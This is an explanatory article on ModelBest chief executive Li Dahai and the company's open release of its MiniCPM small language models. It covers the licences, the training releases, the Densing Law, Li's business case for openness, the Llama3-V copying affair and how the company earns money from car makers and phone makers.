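# Li Dahai and ModelBest's open release of the MiniCPM models

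## Who is Li Dahai, and what does ModelBest release?

Li Dahai is co-founder and chief executive of ModelBest (面壁智能), a Beijing company that trains small language models to run on phones, cars and other devices. Its main models, the MiniCPM family, handle text, images and speech, and anyone can download them and run them on their own machine. Li came from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site where he was a partner and chief technology officer, according to Gasgoo's *ModelBest Completes New Financing Round of Hundreds of Millions of Yuan*.

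The company's scientific side comes from Tsinghua University's natural language processing laboratory. Liu Zhiyuan, an associate professor in Tsinghua's computer science department, is co-founder and chief scientist. Zeng Guoyang, another co-founder, worked under Liu in the laboratory as an undergraduate. A profile of Zeng in the newspaper 北京青年报, *他们让汽车真正长出“大脑”* (2026), traces the group's habit of publishing its work to 2020, when Zeng led a team that trained what the newspaper calls China's first large Chinese-language model. No large collection of Chinese text existed for the training, and no machine room in the country could support it, so the team gathered the text and installed the machines itself. It then published the results to help other researchers enter the field.

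ModelBest was founded in August 2022. According to the same newspaper, the founders had already started OpenBMB earlier that year, as an open-source community meant to make models of ten billion or more parameters easier to train, adapt and run. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in its December 2026 article on the newest MiniCPM model, instead describes OpenBMB as a lab that ModelBest and the Tsinghua laboratory founded jointly. The disagreement may be over whether the founders count as "ModelBest" before they had registered a company. If the newspaper has the order right, they were giving work away before they had a business, and open release cannot have begun as a way to sell MiniCPM, which came two years later. The models still appear under OpenBMB's name.

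### Open weights and open source

A trained language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a short program that combines them. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, customers send text in and get text back, and the company can change or withdraw the model. If it publishes them, users can run the model offline, keep using the same version for years, and alter it. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples, or quantise it, which means storing each number with fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory.

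MiniCPM5-2B, which ModelBest and OpenBMB released on 8 September 2026, has 2,516,756,480 parameters. The "2B" in the name fits the 1.98 billion parameters outside the embedding tables, which turn fragments of words into numbers. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the whole model takes up about five gigabytes. A 4-bit version takes up roughly a quarter of that, which a recent phone can hold.

Someone who has only a model's weights cannot check which texts it was trained on, or repeat the training with one thing changed. Similarly, compiled software runs without its source code but is very hard to study. Open source in the strict sense therefore requires more than open weights, such as the training code and information about the data. Li and the Chinese press use 开源 ("open source") for both kinds of release, so readers cannot tell from the term alone how much ModelBest has released.

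### What came with MiniCPM5-2B

OpenBMB's model page, *MiniCPM5 2B*, offers the weights in four versions, saved at successive points in training: after base training on general text; after a middle stage aimed at particular abilities; after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples; and at the end. Developers who dislike how the finished model behaves can start from an earlier version, and researchers can measure what each stage added. OpenBMB also supplies copies converted for common laptop and phone software, and a small "draft" model that predicts several words ahead for the main model to check, which speeds up the output without changing it. OpenBMB releases all of this under the permissive Apache-2.0 licence.

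The release also includes training datasets, which is less common. OpenBMB published UltraX, a collection of web text for base training, and UltraData-Code, a graded collection of program code. For later stages of training, the release includes 500,000 samples that train the model to act as an agent (using tools over many steps to finish a task) and more than 80,000 problems for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training also used older sets of web text, mathematics and worked examples that OpenBMB had already published.

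The training recipe on the same page has three steps after base and middle training. The team first fine-tuned the model on 400 billion tokens (word fragments) of worked reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning to produce 16 expert models, five of them for agent tasks. Last, it merged the experts into one model by distillation. In distillation, a student model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for every possible next token, at each position, closer to those of the relevant expert. OpenBMB says reinforcement learning and distillation together raised average scores by 10.96 points on its reasoning and general tests and 6.96 points on its agent tests.

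Two further pieces, JustRL II and Meshy, concern reinforcement learning. 智东西's *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, explains both. JustRL II is a method that builds on GRPO, a common technique in which the model writes several answers to one question and each answer is rewarded according to how far it beats the group's average. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, including the wrong turns in a long solution that ends well. JustRL II adds a critic, a second network that estimates partway through how the answer is likely to turn out, so that credit can differ from token to token. Meshy is the software that runs the training. Most such systems have a central controller that schedules each part, but in Meshy the parts that generate answers, score them and update the model are equals, and each starts as soon as its data are ready.

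OpenBMB released MiniCPM5 without its own technical report. It confirmed this when a user pointed out that the "tech report" link on the model's page led to the report for an older model. The training largely follows the recipe of MiniCPM4, from 2025, with adjustments to the data and the later stages. The model's page outlines those later stages, but it does not give the number of tokens used in base training or the proportions of the datasets. The 16 expert models are also missing from the list of downloads. In its reply to the user, OpenBMB calls the new web collection "UltraX-Preview", which suggests that a fuller version exists or is on the way.

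智东西 describes the package as a route that developers can reproduce and verify. That seems fair for the reinforcement learning, where the method, software and problems are all public, but more doubtful for the model as a whole. An outside team with enough computing power could probably build something close to MiniCPM5-2B from these materials, but without the mixture and the adjustments it would have to guess important settings. The release goes well beyond open weights and includes most of what open source in the strict sense requires.

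### The releases since 2024

Zeng told 北京青年报 that the team trained MiniCPM, a light model, as a check while working on its fourth generation of models, found it surprisingly good, and decided to publish it. According to Cheng (2024), in *ModelBest launches new AI large model*, Li said at the February 2024 launch that the model came very close to Mistral-7B, a French model more than three times its size, on general tests and did better in Chinese, mathematics and coding. In 2026 Zeng made a stronger claim, that the 2-billion-parameter model surpassed 8-billion-parameter models from both Google and Mistral.

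The table gives the main text models. The entries up to May 2026 follow the changelog in OpenBMB's *MiniCPM*, the project's code repository.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2024 | MiniCPM-2B | 2 billion | General text model small enough for a phone |
| 5 September 2024 | MiniCPM3-4B | 4 billion | General text model, a match for several models of 7 to 9 billion in OpenBMB's tests |
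| 6 June 2025 | MiniCPM4 | 0.5 and 8 billion | Faster text generation on the chips in devices |
| 5 September 2025 | MiniCPM4.1 | 8 billion | Step-by-step reasoning that the user can switch on or off |
| 11 February 2026 | MiniCPM-SALA | 9 billion | Very long inputs, up to a million tokens |
| 19 May 2026 | MiniCPM5-1B | 1 billion | Local assistants and tool use on weak hardware |
| 8 September 2026 | MiniCPM5-2B | 2.5 billion | Local assistants, coding and agent tasks |
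| 4 December 2026 | MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 billion, about 2.5 billion active | Agent work on phones and PCs |

Unlike the earlier small models, the newest one, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, is a mixture of experts, a network made up of many sub-networks in which each token passes through only a few. All 15 billion parameters have to be stored, but each token takes about as much computation as it would in a much smaller model. Artificial Analysis puts the number of active parameters per token at 2.77 billion, slightly above the 2.5 billion in the name. According to 新浪科技's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026), the model generates 30 tokens a second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max while using about three gigabytes of memory. The full set of experts does not fit in that space, so the software predicts which ones the next layer will need and loads them in advance. The same article reports that the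 model scored 32 points out of 42 on the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, three above the gold-medal line, with two mathematicians marking the proofs. The model used extra computation to draft, check and repair each proof, so the score does not reflect the quality of a quick reply on a phone.

ModelBest announced this model on 4 December, but the weights seem to have been out a little earlier. Artificial Analysis published its test results on 2 December, and Local Model Watch's *「MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B」15BパラメータのMoE言語モデル* (2026) lists a compressed copy by an outside group, Atomic Chat, dated 3 December.

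ModelBest also releases a second line of models for images and sound. MiniCPM-o 4.5, with 9 billion parameters, takes in voice, video and text at once and can listen while it speaks. MiniCPM-V 4.6, which takes several kinds of input, dates from May 2026, according to a headline in the newspaper that published *面壁智能开源 MiniCPM5-2B* (可杨, 2026). OpenBMB's page lists its successor, MiniCPM-V 4.7, which reads images and text, at 35 billion parameters, far more than any model in the table, so "small" now refers to the computation per token as much as to file size.

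### The Densing Law and the turn to devices

ModelBest bases its technical argument for small models on the Densing Law, which researchers from the company and Tsinghua set out in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in November 2025. The law concerns capability density, roughly a model's ability per parameter. To measure it, the researchers estimate how many parameters a model from a fixed reference series would need to do equally well on a set of tests, then divide that number by the tested model's actual parameter count. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4.

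The claim is that the highest density available rises exponentially. If ρ stands for that density and t for time, then

ln ρ = A·t + B

where A and B are constants fitted to the data, and density doubles every (ln 2)/A. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), which borrows the idea for another field, gives the fit as resting on 29 open base models, with a doubling time of about 3.3 months. Another paper from 2026 cites about 3.5 months. Either figure means an eleven- or twelvefold rise in a year. Put the other way round, an ability that needs 8 billion parameters today would need about 4 billion after one doubling and around 700 million after a year.

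This forecast is attractive to a maker of edge models, which run on the user's own device. A phone's memory and battery hardly change during its life, and a car stays on the road even longer, but if the Densing Law holds, the same chip can run a markedly better model every few months. The law gave the company a reason to expect edge models to keep improving, but it did not prompt the move to them. Zeng dates that move to the second half of 2023, more than a year before the paper, and says cloud models used up money with no clear way of earning it back. He also sees practical advantages in edge models: they work in a tunnel or an underground garage, they answer without network delay, and private documents stay on the device.

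How far to trust the law depends on what one wants a small model to do. The researchers concede that nobody can yet measure a model's ability in absolute terms, so their densities are relative and depend on widely used benchmarks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts were stored in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Larger models had stored more. Given that relationship, the law implies that accuracy at a fixed size should rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month, or some 15 points a year. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which is not statistically different from zero. This evidence suggests that small models have become much better at reasoning without storing more facts.

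OpenBMB's own figures for MiniCPM5-2B fit that pattern. The model scores 69.1 on a test of programming problems, compared with 56.4 for Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model from Alibaba. On SuperGPQA, a broad test of specialist knowledge, it scores 40.8 to Qwen's 52.8. Tests like SuperGPQA mix recall with reasoning, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a phone assistant built on such a model should probably look facts up.

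## What reasons does Li Dahai give for releasing the models openly?

Li's main reason is commercial. He explained it most fully on 12 June 2026, when journalists interviewing him during the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence asked why ModelBest still holds to open source despite fierce competition. According to 网易's *对话面壁CEO李大海* (2026), a 智东西 reporter's account of the session, Li answered that open source is a very efficient business model because it reaches potential customers at lower cost. The reporter condensed the exchange, so the wording may not be Li's.

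### Cheap trials for possible customers

Li argues that releasing the models openly makes ModelBest's technical influence more likely to turn into business deals. Employees of a potential customer who are doing basic research, or checking whether a technique works, can try an open model at little cost. The trial gives them solid data and evidence to persuade their superiors.

Suppose a car maker wants voice control that works in a tunnel. 北京青年报 gives five seconds to open a window as an example of a delay drivers won't tolerate. An engineer at the car maker could download MiniCPM5-2B, compress it, load it onto the car's chip, disconnect the network and time the command. If the window opens quickly, the engineer has a result to show a manager before anyone has spoken to a salesperson. To run the same test on a closed model, the engineer would have to ask its developer for the file and probably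 sign a confidentiality agreement, and would need the manager's backing before having any results.

This reasoning suits edge models better than cloud models. A developer can test a closed cloud model over the internet for a few cents, so publishing its weights saves them little. With an edge model, speed, memory use and heat depend on the customer's particular chip. Li told the same journalists that fitting models to chips is the biggest constraint on getting edge models into use. He added that each use depends on a match between the model's abilities, its cost and where it will run. Customers can't confirm that match for a particular phone or dashboard from a published test score, but they might by trying the weights on it for an afternoon.

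When asked what phone makers look for in ModelBest, Li named its ability to keep training models that are highly capable for their size, its close work with chip companies such as Qualcomm, and efficient operation on devices with limited power. He did not mention open release. This is compatible with his reasons for openness, since open release may lead customers to test a model and the other qualities may persuade them to buy. Customers can use the published files to check a model's ability and power use, but not how well ModelBest works with Qualcomm.

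Li's argument is weaker on why companies would choose MiniCPM and why they would then pay ModelBest. Trying one open model is cheap, but a company now has dozens to choose from. Zhang Yi, who runs the Chinese research firm iiMedia, told the newspaper 证券日报 for *国产大模型开源提速生态卡位战进入落地周期* (2026) that the rapid growth in open models has raised companies' selection costs, and that the terms for commercial use differ from one model to the next. The Apache-2.0 licence spares MiniCPM's users most of the trouble over terms, but they still have to test the models. A company that likes MiniCPM can also keep using the free model without paying anyone. Counting how many of ModelBest's paying customers began with a download could test Li's claim.

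A set of ModelBest slides, *端侧通用人工智能大模型发展趋势及技术解析* (2024), illustrates the "technical influence" in Li's answer. The German industrial group Siemens hosts the slides on its open-source website. ModelBest used them to present OpenBMB's high standing on the code-sharing site GitHub and to pass on a comment from a developer abroad who had found one of the models very helpful for people with impaired sight. The slides show the company presenting its reputation among developers to the engineers of a large manufacturer, the kind of audience Li's argument depends on, though they do not establish that Siemens was a possible customer.

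### Developers and the wider field

Li describes ModelBest as "infrastructure for edge models". In June 2026 he said this meant continuing to release leading base models that equip more developers, directly serving device makers with large sales, and trying out its own hardware for new kinds of AI device. Only the first of these is obviously linked to openness, and in describing it Li mentions developers, not buyers. In his reported remarks, he did not explain what ModelBest gains from developers who never pay it.

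Yuan Chuanxi, a reporter for 证券日报, thinks ModelBest opens its data and training recipes to tie developers and device makers to its models. This is an outsider's inference, but the mechanism is familiar from other software. A developer who has fine-tuned MiniCPM, adjusted it to a chip and built an app around its behavior would have to repeat much of that work to change models. The tie is probably loose, however, because the common laptop and phone software that runs MiniCPM also runs rival models.

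Yuan quotes an unnamed industry analyst who uses "infrastructure" in a much less flattering sense than Li does. The analyst expects companies that find a way to get paid to pull ahead quickly, and the rest to become mere suppliers of infrastructure. Li also plans to work directly for device makers, so the warning applies only to the part of his plan that serves developers for free.

A letter to staff that Li, Liu Zhiyuan and other co-founders issued in August 2026 also suggests that they treat open release as a means to other goals. 智东西's *李大海、刘知远等联创发全员信* (2026) lists the letter's three priorities: advancing edge models in line with the Densing Law, spreading proven industry projects to many more customers, and using AI to reorganise the company's own work. Open release is not one of them, although the founders mention the open models' downloads as an achievement. They may, however, have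 seen no need to announce a practice that was already four years old.

In July 2026, Li also spoke about competitors and partners entering the market for edge AI. 黄 (2026), in *WAIC大咖说*, interviewed him at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai about the industry's prospects and the competition ahead. Li replied that a company alone in its industry may be driving against the traffic, and that new entrants confirmed ModelBest's early judgement. He said that one company has limited "bandwidth" for innovation in so large a field, and that many companies together widen it, so the industry finds valuable uses sooner. Li was not discussing the publication of weights, so the remark should not count among his reasons for it, although readers could easily take it for a defence of open source.

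Other Chinese developers do use the same thought to argue for openness. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, a moderator asked panelists why their companies had chosen open source. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen models, answered that leading companies neglect many problems, such as less common languages and specialist trades, and that open models let other people work on them (贾, 2026, *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来*). Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said that the company wants artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human intelligence, to arrive sooner. Feng Wen of MiniMax said that companies spare the whole industry repeated trial and error when they publish experimental data and engineering methods.

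Li's talk of reaching customers is much plainer than these answers, perhaps partly because of the occasion. The Wuzhen speakers were on stage at an international conference about openness, and Li was answering journalists who wanted to know how a company can survive while giving its product away.

### The Llama3-V case

A company benefits from technical influence only if people know whose work they are using. In mid-2024, students at Stanford passed off one of ModelBest's models as their own.

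The model was MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which handles images as well as text. ModelBest and Tsinghua had built it on Llama 3, an open-weight language model from the American company Meta. On 29 May 2024 the students announced a model called Llama3-V. According to Global Times' *China runs to be one of top global players in AI model* (2024), they claimed that it performed comparably to GPT-4V, then OpenAI's image-reading model, and could be trained for less than $500. It soon reached the top four on the trending list of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

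Zeng Guoyang later told the newspaper 环球时报 that ModelBest first learned of the problem from GitHub users. 杨, 胡 and 王 report in *98年“AI天才”、面壁智能CTO曾国洋* that, by his account, the company followed up the users' reports, gathered evidence and established that the Stanford model was its own model repackaged.

Internet users found that Llama3-V's code was MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5's code with the formatting changed. Li said that checks had also found that the two models gave highly similar answers, including the same errors. Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because two good models will often both be right, but there are many ways to be wrong. Li added that some of the relevant data was not yet public. If Llama3-V reproduced what MiniCPM had learned from that data, training on public material could hardly explain it. The $500 figure also looks less remarkable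 if someone else had already paid for most of the training.

The students apologised by email and deleted the code and the product. Christopher Manning, then director of Stanford's AI laboratory, publicly condemned the copying and called MiniCPM a good piece of open-source work. Li's public response was mild. Global Times reported him saying that the team hoped its work would receive more attention and recognition, "but not in this way", and calling for an open, cooperative and trusting community. 杨 and colleagues met him and Liu at the Beijing Academy conference that June and found both men trying hard to play the matter down.

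The students' offence was hiding where their model came from, not building on another team's model. ModelBest had itself built on Llama 3, as Liu acknowledged when he wrote about the case on Zhihu, Li's former company. He said that open sharing rests on keeping to the licences, trusting other contributors and respecting earlier work. Open release had made the copying easy, but it also helped expose it, since outsiders could compare the two sets of code.

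Liu and Zeng differed slightly over what the affair did for Chinese models. Zeng said it had brought ModelBest considerable support and shown more people that many Chinese open models deserve attention. Liu told Global Times that an isolated case was not worth extended discussion, although it gave people a view of the creativity and influence of China's open models. He said these models had attracted notice before the copying. By his account, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 had quickly risen to the top of Hugging Face's trending list and stayed on the list for about a week. Zeng described China and the United States as chasing each other, while Liu said China was still catching up.

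Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote more bluntly on X that MiniCPM had received much less attention, "including from me", and that since the results were similar, the main reason seemed to be that it came from a Chinese laboratory and not from a famous American university. The case is close to a natural experiment, because nearly the same model appeared under two names. But it isn't a clean one, because the Stanford version also came with the claim about $500, which would have drawn attention under any name. Liu's account of the trending list also suggests that Hugging Face users had noticed the original.

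One could also argue from this case that openness helps a little-known company gain credibility, because strangers can test its claims. This would fit Li's wish for recognition and his later remark about technical influence, but he has not given it as his reason for publishing the models.

The argument may also be getting weaker. Wang Tiezhen, who worked with Chinese developers at Hugging Face until May 2026, said in DeepTech's *对话前Hugging Face王铁震* (2026) that a single open release would struggle to draw worldwide attention this year because there are now more new models than people can follow. He did not discuss ModelBest, but he also complained that open models, which once ran on a single gaming card, have grown so large that users must rent a machine with eight data-centre chips, putting the models out of ordinary developers' reach. This works in ModelBest's favour, because those developers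 can still run MiniCPM's small models.

### What Li's colleagues say

Li's co-founders talk more about research than about customers. Zeng told 北京青年报 that OpenBMB's influence in academic circles has helped a great deal in attracting more and more people to the company. Researchers who already know a team's tools and papers need less persuading to join it. This may matter as much as finding customers, since ModelBest competes for staff with Alibaba and other far larger employers. But Zeng describes recruitment as an effect of openness, which doesn't show that the founders published their work in order to recruit.

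Liu argued more from principle. In his Zhihu post on the Llama3-V case, he wrote that the rapid progress of AI depends on people around the world sharing algorithms, data and models. ModelBest also has a practical interest in this sharing continuing, because it has built on other people's published work, including Llama 3. 北京青年报 describes the group's motive in 2020 as a wish to help other researchers, which fits Liu's view, but the words are the newspaper's and not a founder's.

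### Have Li's reasons changed?

In 2024 Li spoke of recognition and trust within a community, and in 2026 he spoke of lower costs and business deals. The change may reflect the different occasions, since in 2024 he was responding to a case of copying, when talk of winning customers would have been out of place, and in 2026 he was answering a question about competition. Recognition is also part of his 2026 argument, in the form of technical influence that is supposed to lead to contracts. It is unclear whether DeepSeek's worldwide success with an open model in early 2025 changed his thinking or only made it easier to defend open release as a business decision.

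## How does ModelBest earn money from models it gives away, and what does it keep back?

ModelBest gives away general models and sells the work of getting them to run well in particular products. Its customers include car makers and Samsung. It has not published its revenue, so outsiders cannot tell whether its sales cover its costs.

### From registration to Apache-2.0

Companies can use MiniCPM models released under Apache-2.0 in their products without paying ModelBest a fee. They can also change the models and sell the result, as long as they pass on the licence and the original notices and mark the files they have changed. ModelBest cannot later withdraw this permission from users who follow the terms.

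The license terms were stricter at first. In 2024 the code was already under Apache-2.0, but the weights had a separate MiniCPM Model License. Researchers could use the weights freely, while companies could use them at no charge after registering through a questionnaire. By June 2025, when MiniCPM4 came out, Apache-2.0 covered the weights as well.

When ModelBest dropped registration, it gave up a list of companies that wanted to use its models commercially. The list was useful to a business that regards open release as a cheap way to find customers. A manufacturer can now build MiniCPM into a product without ModelBest knowing. In exchange, engineers can start a trial without asking anyone, and their lawyers will already know the licence.

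Yao Yuan, ModelBest's co-chief scientist, told reporters in November 2026 that many current customers had used an open model, liked it and then contacted the company (辛, 2026, *对话面壁智能姚远*). This is the most direct support so far for Li's argument about customer trials, though Yao gave no number and has an obvious interest in saying so.

### What customers pay for

At a June 2026 panel, Li said people should not confuse a general technology with a general business. In his view, few businesses are general, and a good one usually needs a model optimised to the extreme. 每日经济新闻's *如何跨越“同质化”与商业深水区？* (2026) reports that he compared a model to an engine, which engineers have to design together with the vehicle. He gave the example of Anthropic, whose strength he attributed to exceptional coding ability built on a general model.

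MiniCPM-V 4.7, the 35-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, shows how much work can remain after the weights are public. Yao explained that a good phone with 12 gigabytes of memory can spare at most about eight for a model, while this one takes about 15 even at 4 bits per parameter. The phone's flash storage has plenty of room, but it is slow. When the team fetched each group of parameters only when the model needed it, an iPhone 17 Pro Max produced three tokens a second. ModelBest considers 15 a second fluent and anything below eight noticeably halting.

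The team then wrote the predictive loading software, and MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B now also uses an improved version of it. In most situations the software has over 80 percent of the needed parameters ready in time. A wrong guess slows the model down but does not change the answer, because the model still selects which parameters to use. In less than a month the speed rose from three tokens a second to 13. A newer iPhone raised it to 20, and a second version of the software raised it to more than 30, with a loss of precision that Yao called almost negligible. He said phone makers and chip companies now mainly ask whether a model can be faster, larger or less power-hungry. Power consumption is still a weak point. Cai Tianchi, a researcher at ModelBest, said it is currently about the same as that of a large mobile game.

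Compression is another part of the work. Li told journalists at the June group interview that 1.58 bits per parameter is probably the limit, 网易 reports. That is the size of a parameter that can take only three values, since log₂3 ≈ 1.58. The parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model would then take up about 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits. Rounding a finished model so coarsely would damage it, so ModelBest accounts for the three values from the first step of training. Li Yuxuan, who heads the company's AI infrastructure, said the team's training of this kind on Huawei chips had reached 95 percent of the efficiency of ordinary training. OpenBMB offers three-valued models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters for download, but a customer with a different chip or a larger model would still need somebody to repeat the work.

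Device makers also have a financial reason to want edge models. Li said at the June panel that people who buy a phone or a car won't pay a monthly subscription for its AI. The manufacturer is paid once, but if the assistant runs in the cloud, the manufacturer pays for computing every time an owner speaks to it. Li concluded that anything the device can handle should run on the device.

### Cars

ModelBest sells car makers a finished system called SuperMate, which runs on the car's own chips. It launched the system at the Beijing motor show in April 2026. In a demonstration, a passenger said "I feel a bit carsick", and the system opened a window and adjusted the suspension. *2026北京国际车展* (李, 2026), a 环球网 report, lists three parts: MiniCPM-o 4.5, the voice and video model; software that works out what the user wants and plans the steps; and a local store of the user's habits. Anyone can download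 MiniCPM-o 4.5, but a rival would still have to build the other two parts and connect all three to the windows, seats and suspension of a particular car.

The first cars with ModelBest's models reached buyers in autumn 2025. Geely's Galaxy M9 went on sale in September with a model that controls fog lights and windows and watches over children. Changan Mazda began delivering the EZ-60 in October, with an agent that operates the car's screen menus for the driver. Li dates the company's formal start of mass production to the fourth quarter, which is when the Mazda deliveries began but after the Geely went on sale. SAIC Volkswagen and GAC have also chosen ModelBest as a supplier for future cars.

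With a later feature, the car checks itself for faults after a collision and analyses its camera images, which takes 30 seconds to a minute. It gives the driver instructions on where to move and which photographs to take, and sends its findings to the driver's phone. A larger cloud model then drafts an account of who was at fault and estimates the repair bill. Qian Bingqin, who runs the product, told 北京青年报 that cars with this feature would go into production before the end of 2026. Co-founder Zeng Guoyang said in the same article that ModelBest had no direct competitor in edge models for cars, because Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao mainly offer car makers cloud systems. But Alibaba also publishes small models, and nothing obvious prevents it from entering this market.

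How car makers pay ModelBest is not public. A fee per car would bring in more as car sales grew, but if the fee were per project, ModelBest would need to find new projects every year.

### Samsung and the choice of partners

China requires companies to register generative AI services with its internet regulator before offering them to the public. In July 2026 the regulator published a list of seven services that run on phones. 黄 reports that Samsung chose MiniCPM for its entry, while Apple used Qwen and Baidu. Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026) adds that several Samsung flagship devices will come with MiniCPM preinstalled. The registration covers China, so it does not show that Samsung will use MiniCPM elsewhere.

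Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo are on the same list with services under their own names, and some phone makers still insist on developing their own models. Li expects this to change. He said outside suppliers now provide about 70 percent of the technology in self-driving systems and car makers develop the rest, and ModelBest thinks the phone industry may divide the work similarly. The comparison favours his company and may not hold for the largest phone makers, which have far more engineers than ModelBest and can spread the cost of a model over many millions of phones.

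Li told 黄 that he considers three things before taking on a partner or a market: whether it really needs AI on the device, whether ModelBest can repeat the work at scale, and whether it can make a profit. Repeatability matters a great deal to a company that sells engineering, because if every new car or phone needs months of separate work, costs rise almost as fast as sales. The founders seem to know this. According to 智东西, they wrote in an August letter that the company was moving from proving its model to a leap in scale, and that it would look for partners in industries including consumer electronics, manufacturing, education and law.

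ModelBest also has several smaller lines of business. Li says its agents have helped judges since 2024. The company sells the Pinecone Pie, a development board for building AI devices, and works with Yiwu Aerospace on models that analyse images aboard satellites. According to 新浪科技, it also runs MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B on its own servers, where developers can connect it to coding tools such as Codex. Hosting is the usual way to charge for a model, but a company that has published the weights has little protection from competitors, because any cloud provider can host the same weights.

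### Funding

Investors put more than 5 billion yuan into ModelBest in the first half of 2026, and the latest round valued it at more than 20 billion yuan, according to 黄. That round's investors included the state-backed funds 中网投, 国新基金 and 建投投资. ModelBest can therefore afford, for now, to publish models whether or not they bring in sales. Without revenue figures, outsiders can't tell how long it could keep doing so if investors lost interest.

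### Below the waterline

In the June interview, a journalist asked Li whether open source trains a company's competitors. He replied that open models and frameworks would affect competition, but not very substantially. He said the core of ModelBest's competitiveness is still "below the iceberg", meaning the part under the water.

His other remarks and the company's releases suggest that he partly means the methods for producing the next model. ModelBest has what it calls a model wind tunnel, which uses experiments on small models to predict how a large one will turn out, so that the company makes fewer expensive mistakes. For MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, it also used agents to create millions of practice environments and difficult tasks, and merged 22 specialist models into one. Someone who downloads the finished model can't repeat this work from the weights alone.

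A competitor could not easily copy ModelBest's industry relationships from any file, and would need time and its own customers to build similar ones. Li says that ModelBest and Qualcomm now work together at the design stage. ModelBest has also adapted its models to chips from Intel, MediaTek, AMD and Nvidia, and works with the car-parts suppliers Desay SV and ThunderSoft.

The reply is convincing about small rivals, who could copy the weights but would struggle with everything else. It is less convincing about Alibaba or Xiaomi, which have their own engineers, customers and dealings with chip makers. They could combine a training method or dataset that ModelBest has published with larger resources of their own, so open release may give the most help to ModelBest's most threatening competitors.

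Asked how Chinese model companies should balance self-reliance with global cooperation, Li said that openness does not mean releasing one's technology without limit. He distinguishes cooperation from exporting technology. Cooperation, to him, means flexible commercial arrangements and respect for the needs of foreign customers. He said ModelBest would follow China's official guidance on technology exports when it works abroad. This limit presumably matters more for unpublished technology, such as training methods or work done for a particular chip, than for the weights, which people in most countries can already download. Li did not say which technologies the guidance would stop ModelBest from sharing.

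Li does not appear to have spoken publicly about the misuse of released weights. When asked a general question about safety at the June panel, he said that societies learn from their mistakes, as aviation did from its accidents, and that AI makes security holes quicker to find and fix. This argument is harder to apply to open weights, because ModelBest can publish a corrected model but cannot recall the copies people already have.

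### How fast a released model loses its value

The Densing Law offers another possible answer to the worry about competitors. In the form that Gasgoo gives, the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves every 3.5 months. If a model has N₀ parameters today, the size needed to match it after t months is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/3.5)

For a 10-billion-parameter model after a year, this gives 10 × 2^(−12/3.5) ≈ 0.93 billion parameters. A model of that size would do the same work with less than a tenth of the memory. After six months, the figure is about 3 billion. With the slightly shorter doubling time of 3.3 months, the one-year figure is about 800 million.

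In June, Li gave an example that allows a rough check of the law. He said that MiniCPM5-1B, released in May 2026, had scored 17.6 on Artificial Analysis's index, and that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had scored a few tenths of a point higher with about 200 billion parameters. A 200-fold reduction in parameters is about 7.6 halvings, which over 24 months means one halving about every 3.1 months. This is close to the law's rate, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's size when it released the model, and a single index can overstate the ability of a small model trained for similar tests.

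If the law holds, ModelBest may lose little by giving a model away, because whatever a competitor gains from it will be out of date within a year. Li does not draw this inference in his reported remarks. It is somewhat persuasive for edge models, where a tenfold saving in memory can determine whether a product is possible.

This argument has several problems, though. The law describes the best models from all developers together, so it gives no reason to think that ModelBest, rather than a competitor, will make the smaller replacement. ModelBest also publishes many of its datasets and training methods, which probably lose value more slowly than weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that newer models of a given size don't hold noticeably more facts than older ones, so stored knowledge may hardly lose value at all, and a competitor who wants a model that knows a lot could keep using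 an old one.

By the same arithmetic, a car maker that buys a model from ModelBest today can expect a much better one of the same size next year. This could bring ModelBest regular income if the car maker pays for updates, but the car maker could equally wait for next year's free release.

### Does openness pay for itself?

University of Florida economists Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that, on average, the short-term benefits to companies of opening their models are less than half the immediate costs. This goes against the most natural reading of Li's claim that open source is a very efficient business model.

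Jamison and Yu combined data from Hugging Face with the documentation that developers publish, and used them to measure how open each model was, how good it was and how many people adopted it. Their economic model has two stages. First the owner chooses a degree of openness, O, up to a maximum of 1 for a fully open model. Then other developers choose which model to build on. The appeal of model j to a developer is roughly

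D = A·q + β·O + γ·q·O + α·p + other factors

where q is the model's quality, p is the cost of using it, and the remaining letters are weights to be estimated. Each model's share of developers is exp(D) for that model, divided by 1 plus the sum of exp(D) over all models. The 1 stands for the choice of using no model at all.

An open model is easier to adapt than a closed one, but its users have to do the integration, debugging and upkeep that the owner of a closed model would do for them. ModelBest sells this work, so it may earn money from a burden that puts some developers off open models.

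In the economic model, openness also has a delayed benefit. The owner of an open model learns from the data, applications and experience that developers produce when they build on it. The next model is then better and attracts more developers. Jamison and Yu conclude that companies accept the short-term loss because of this long-term gain.

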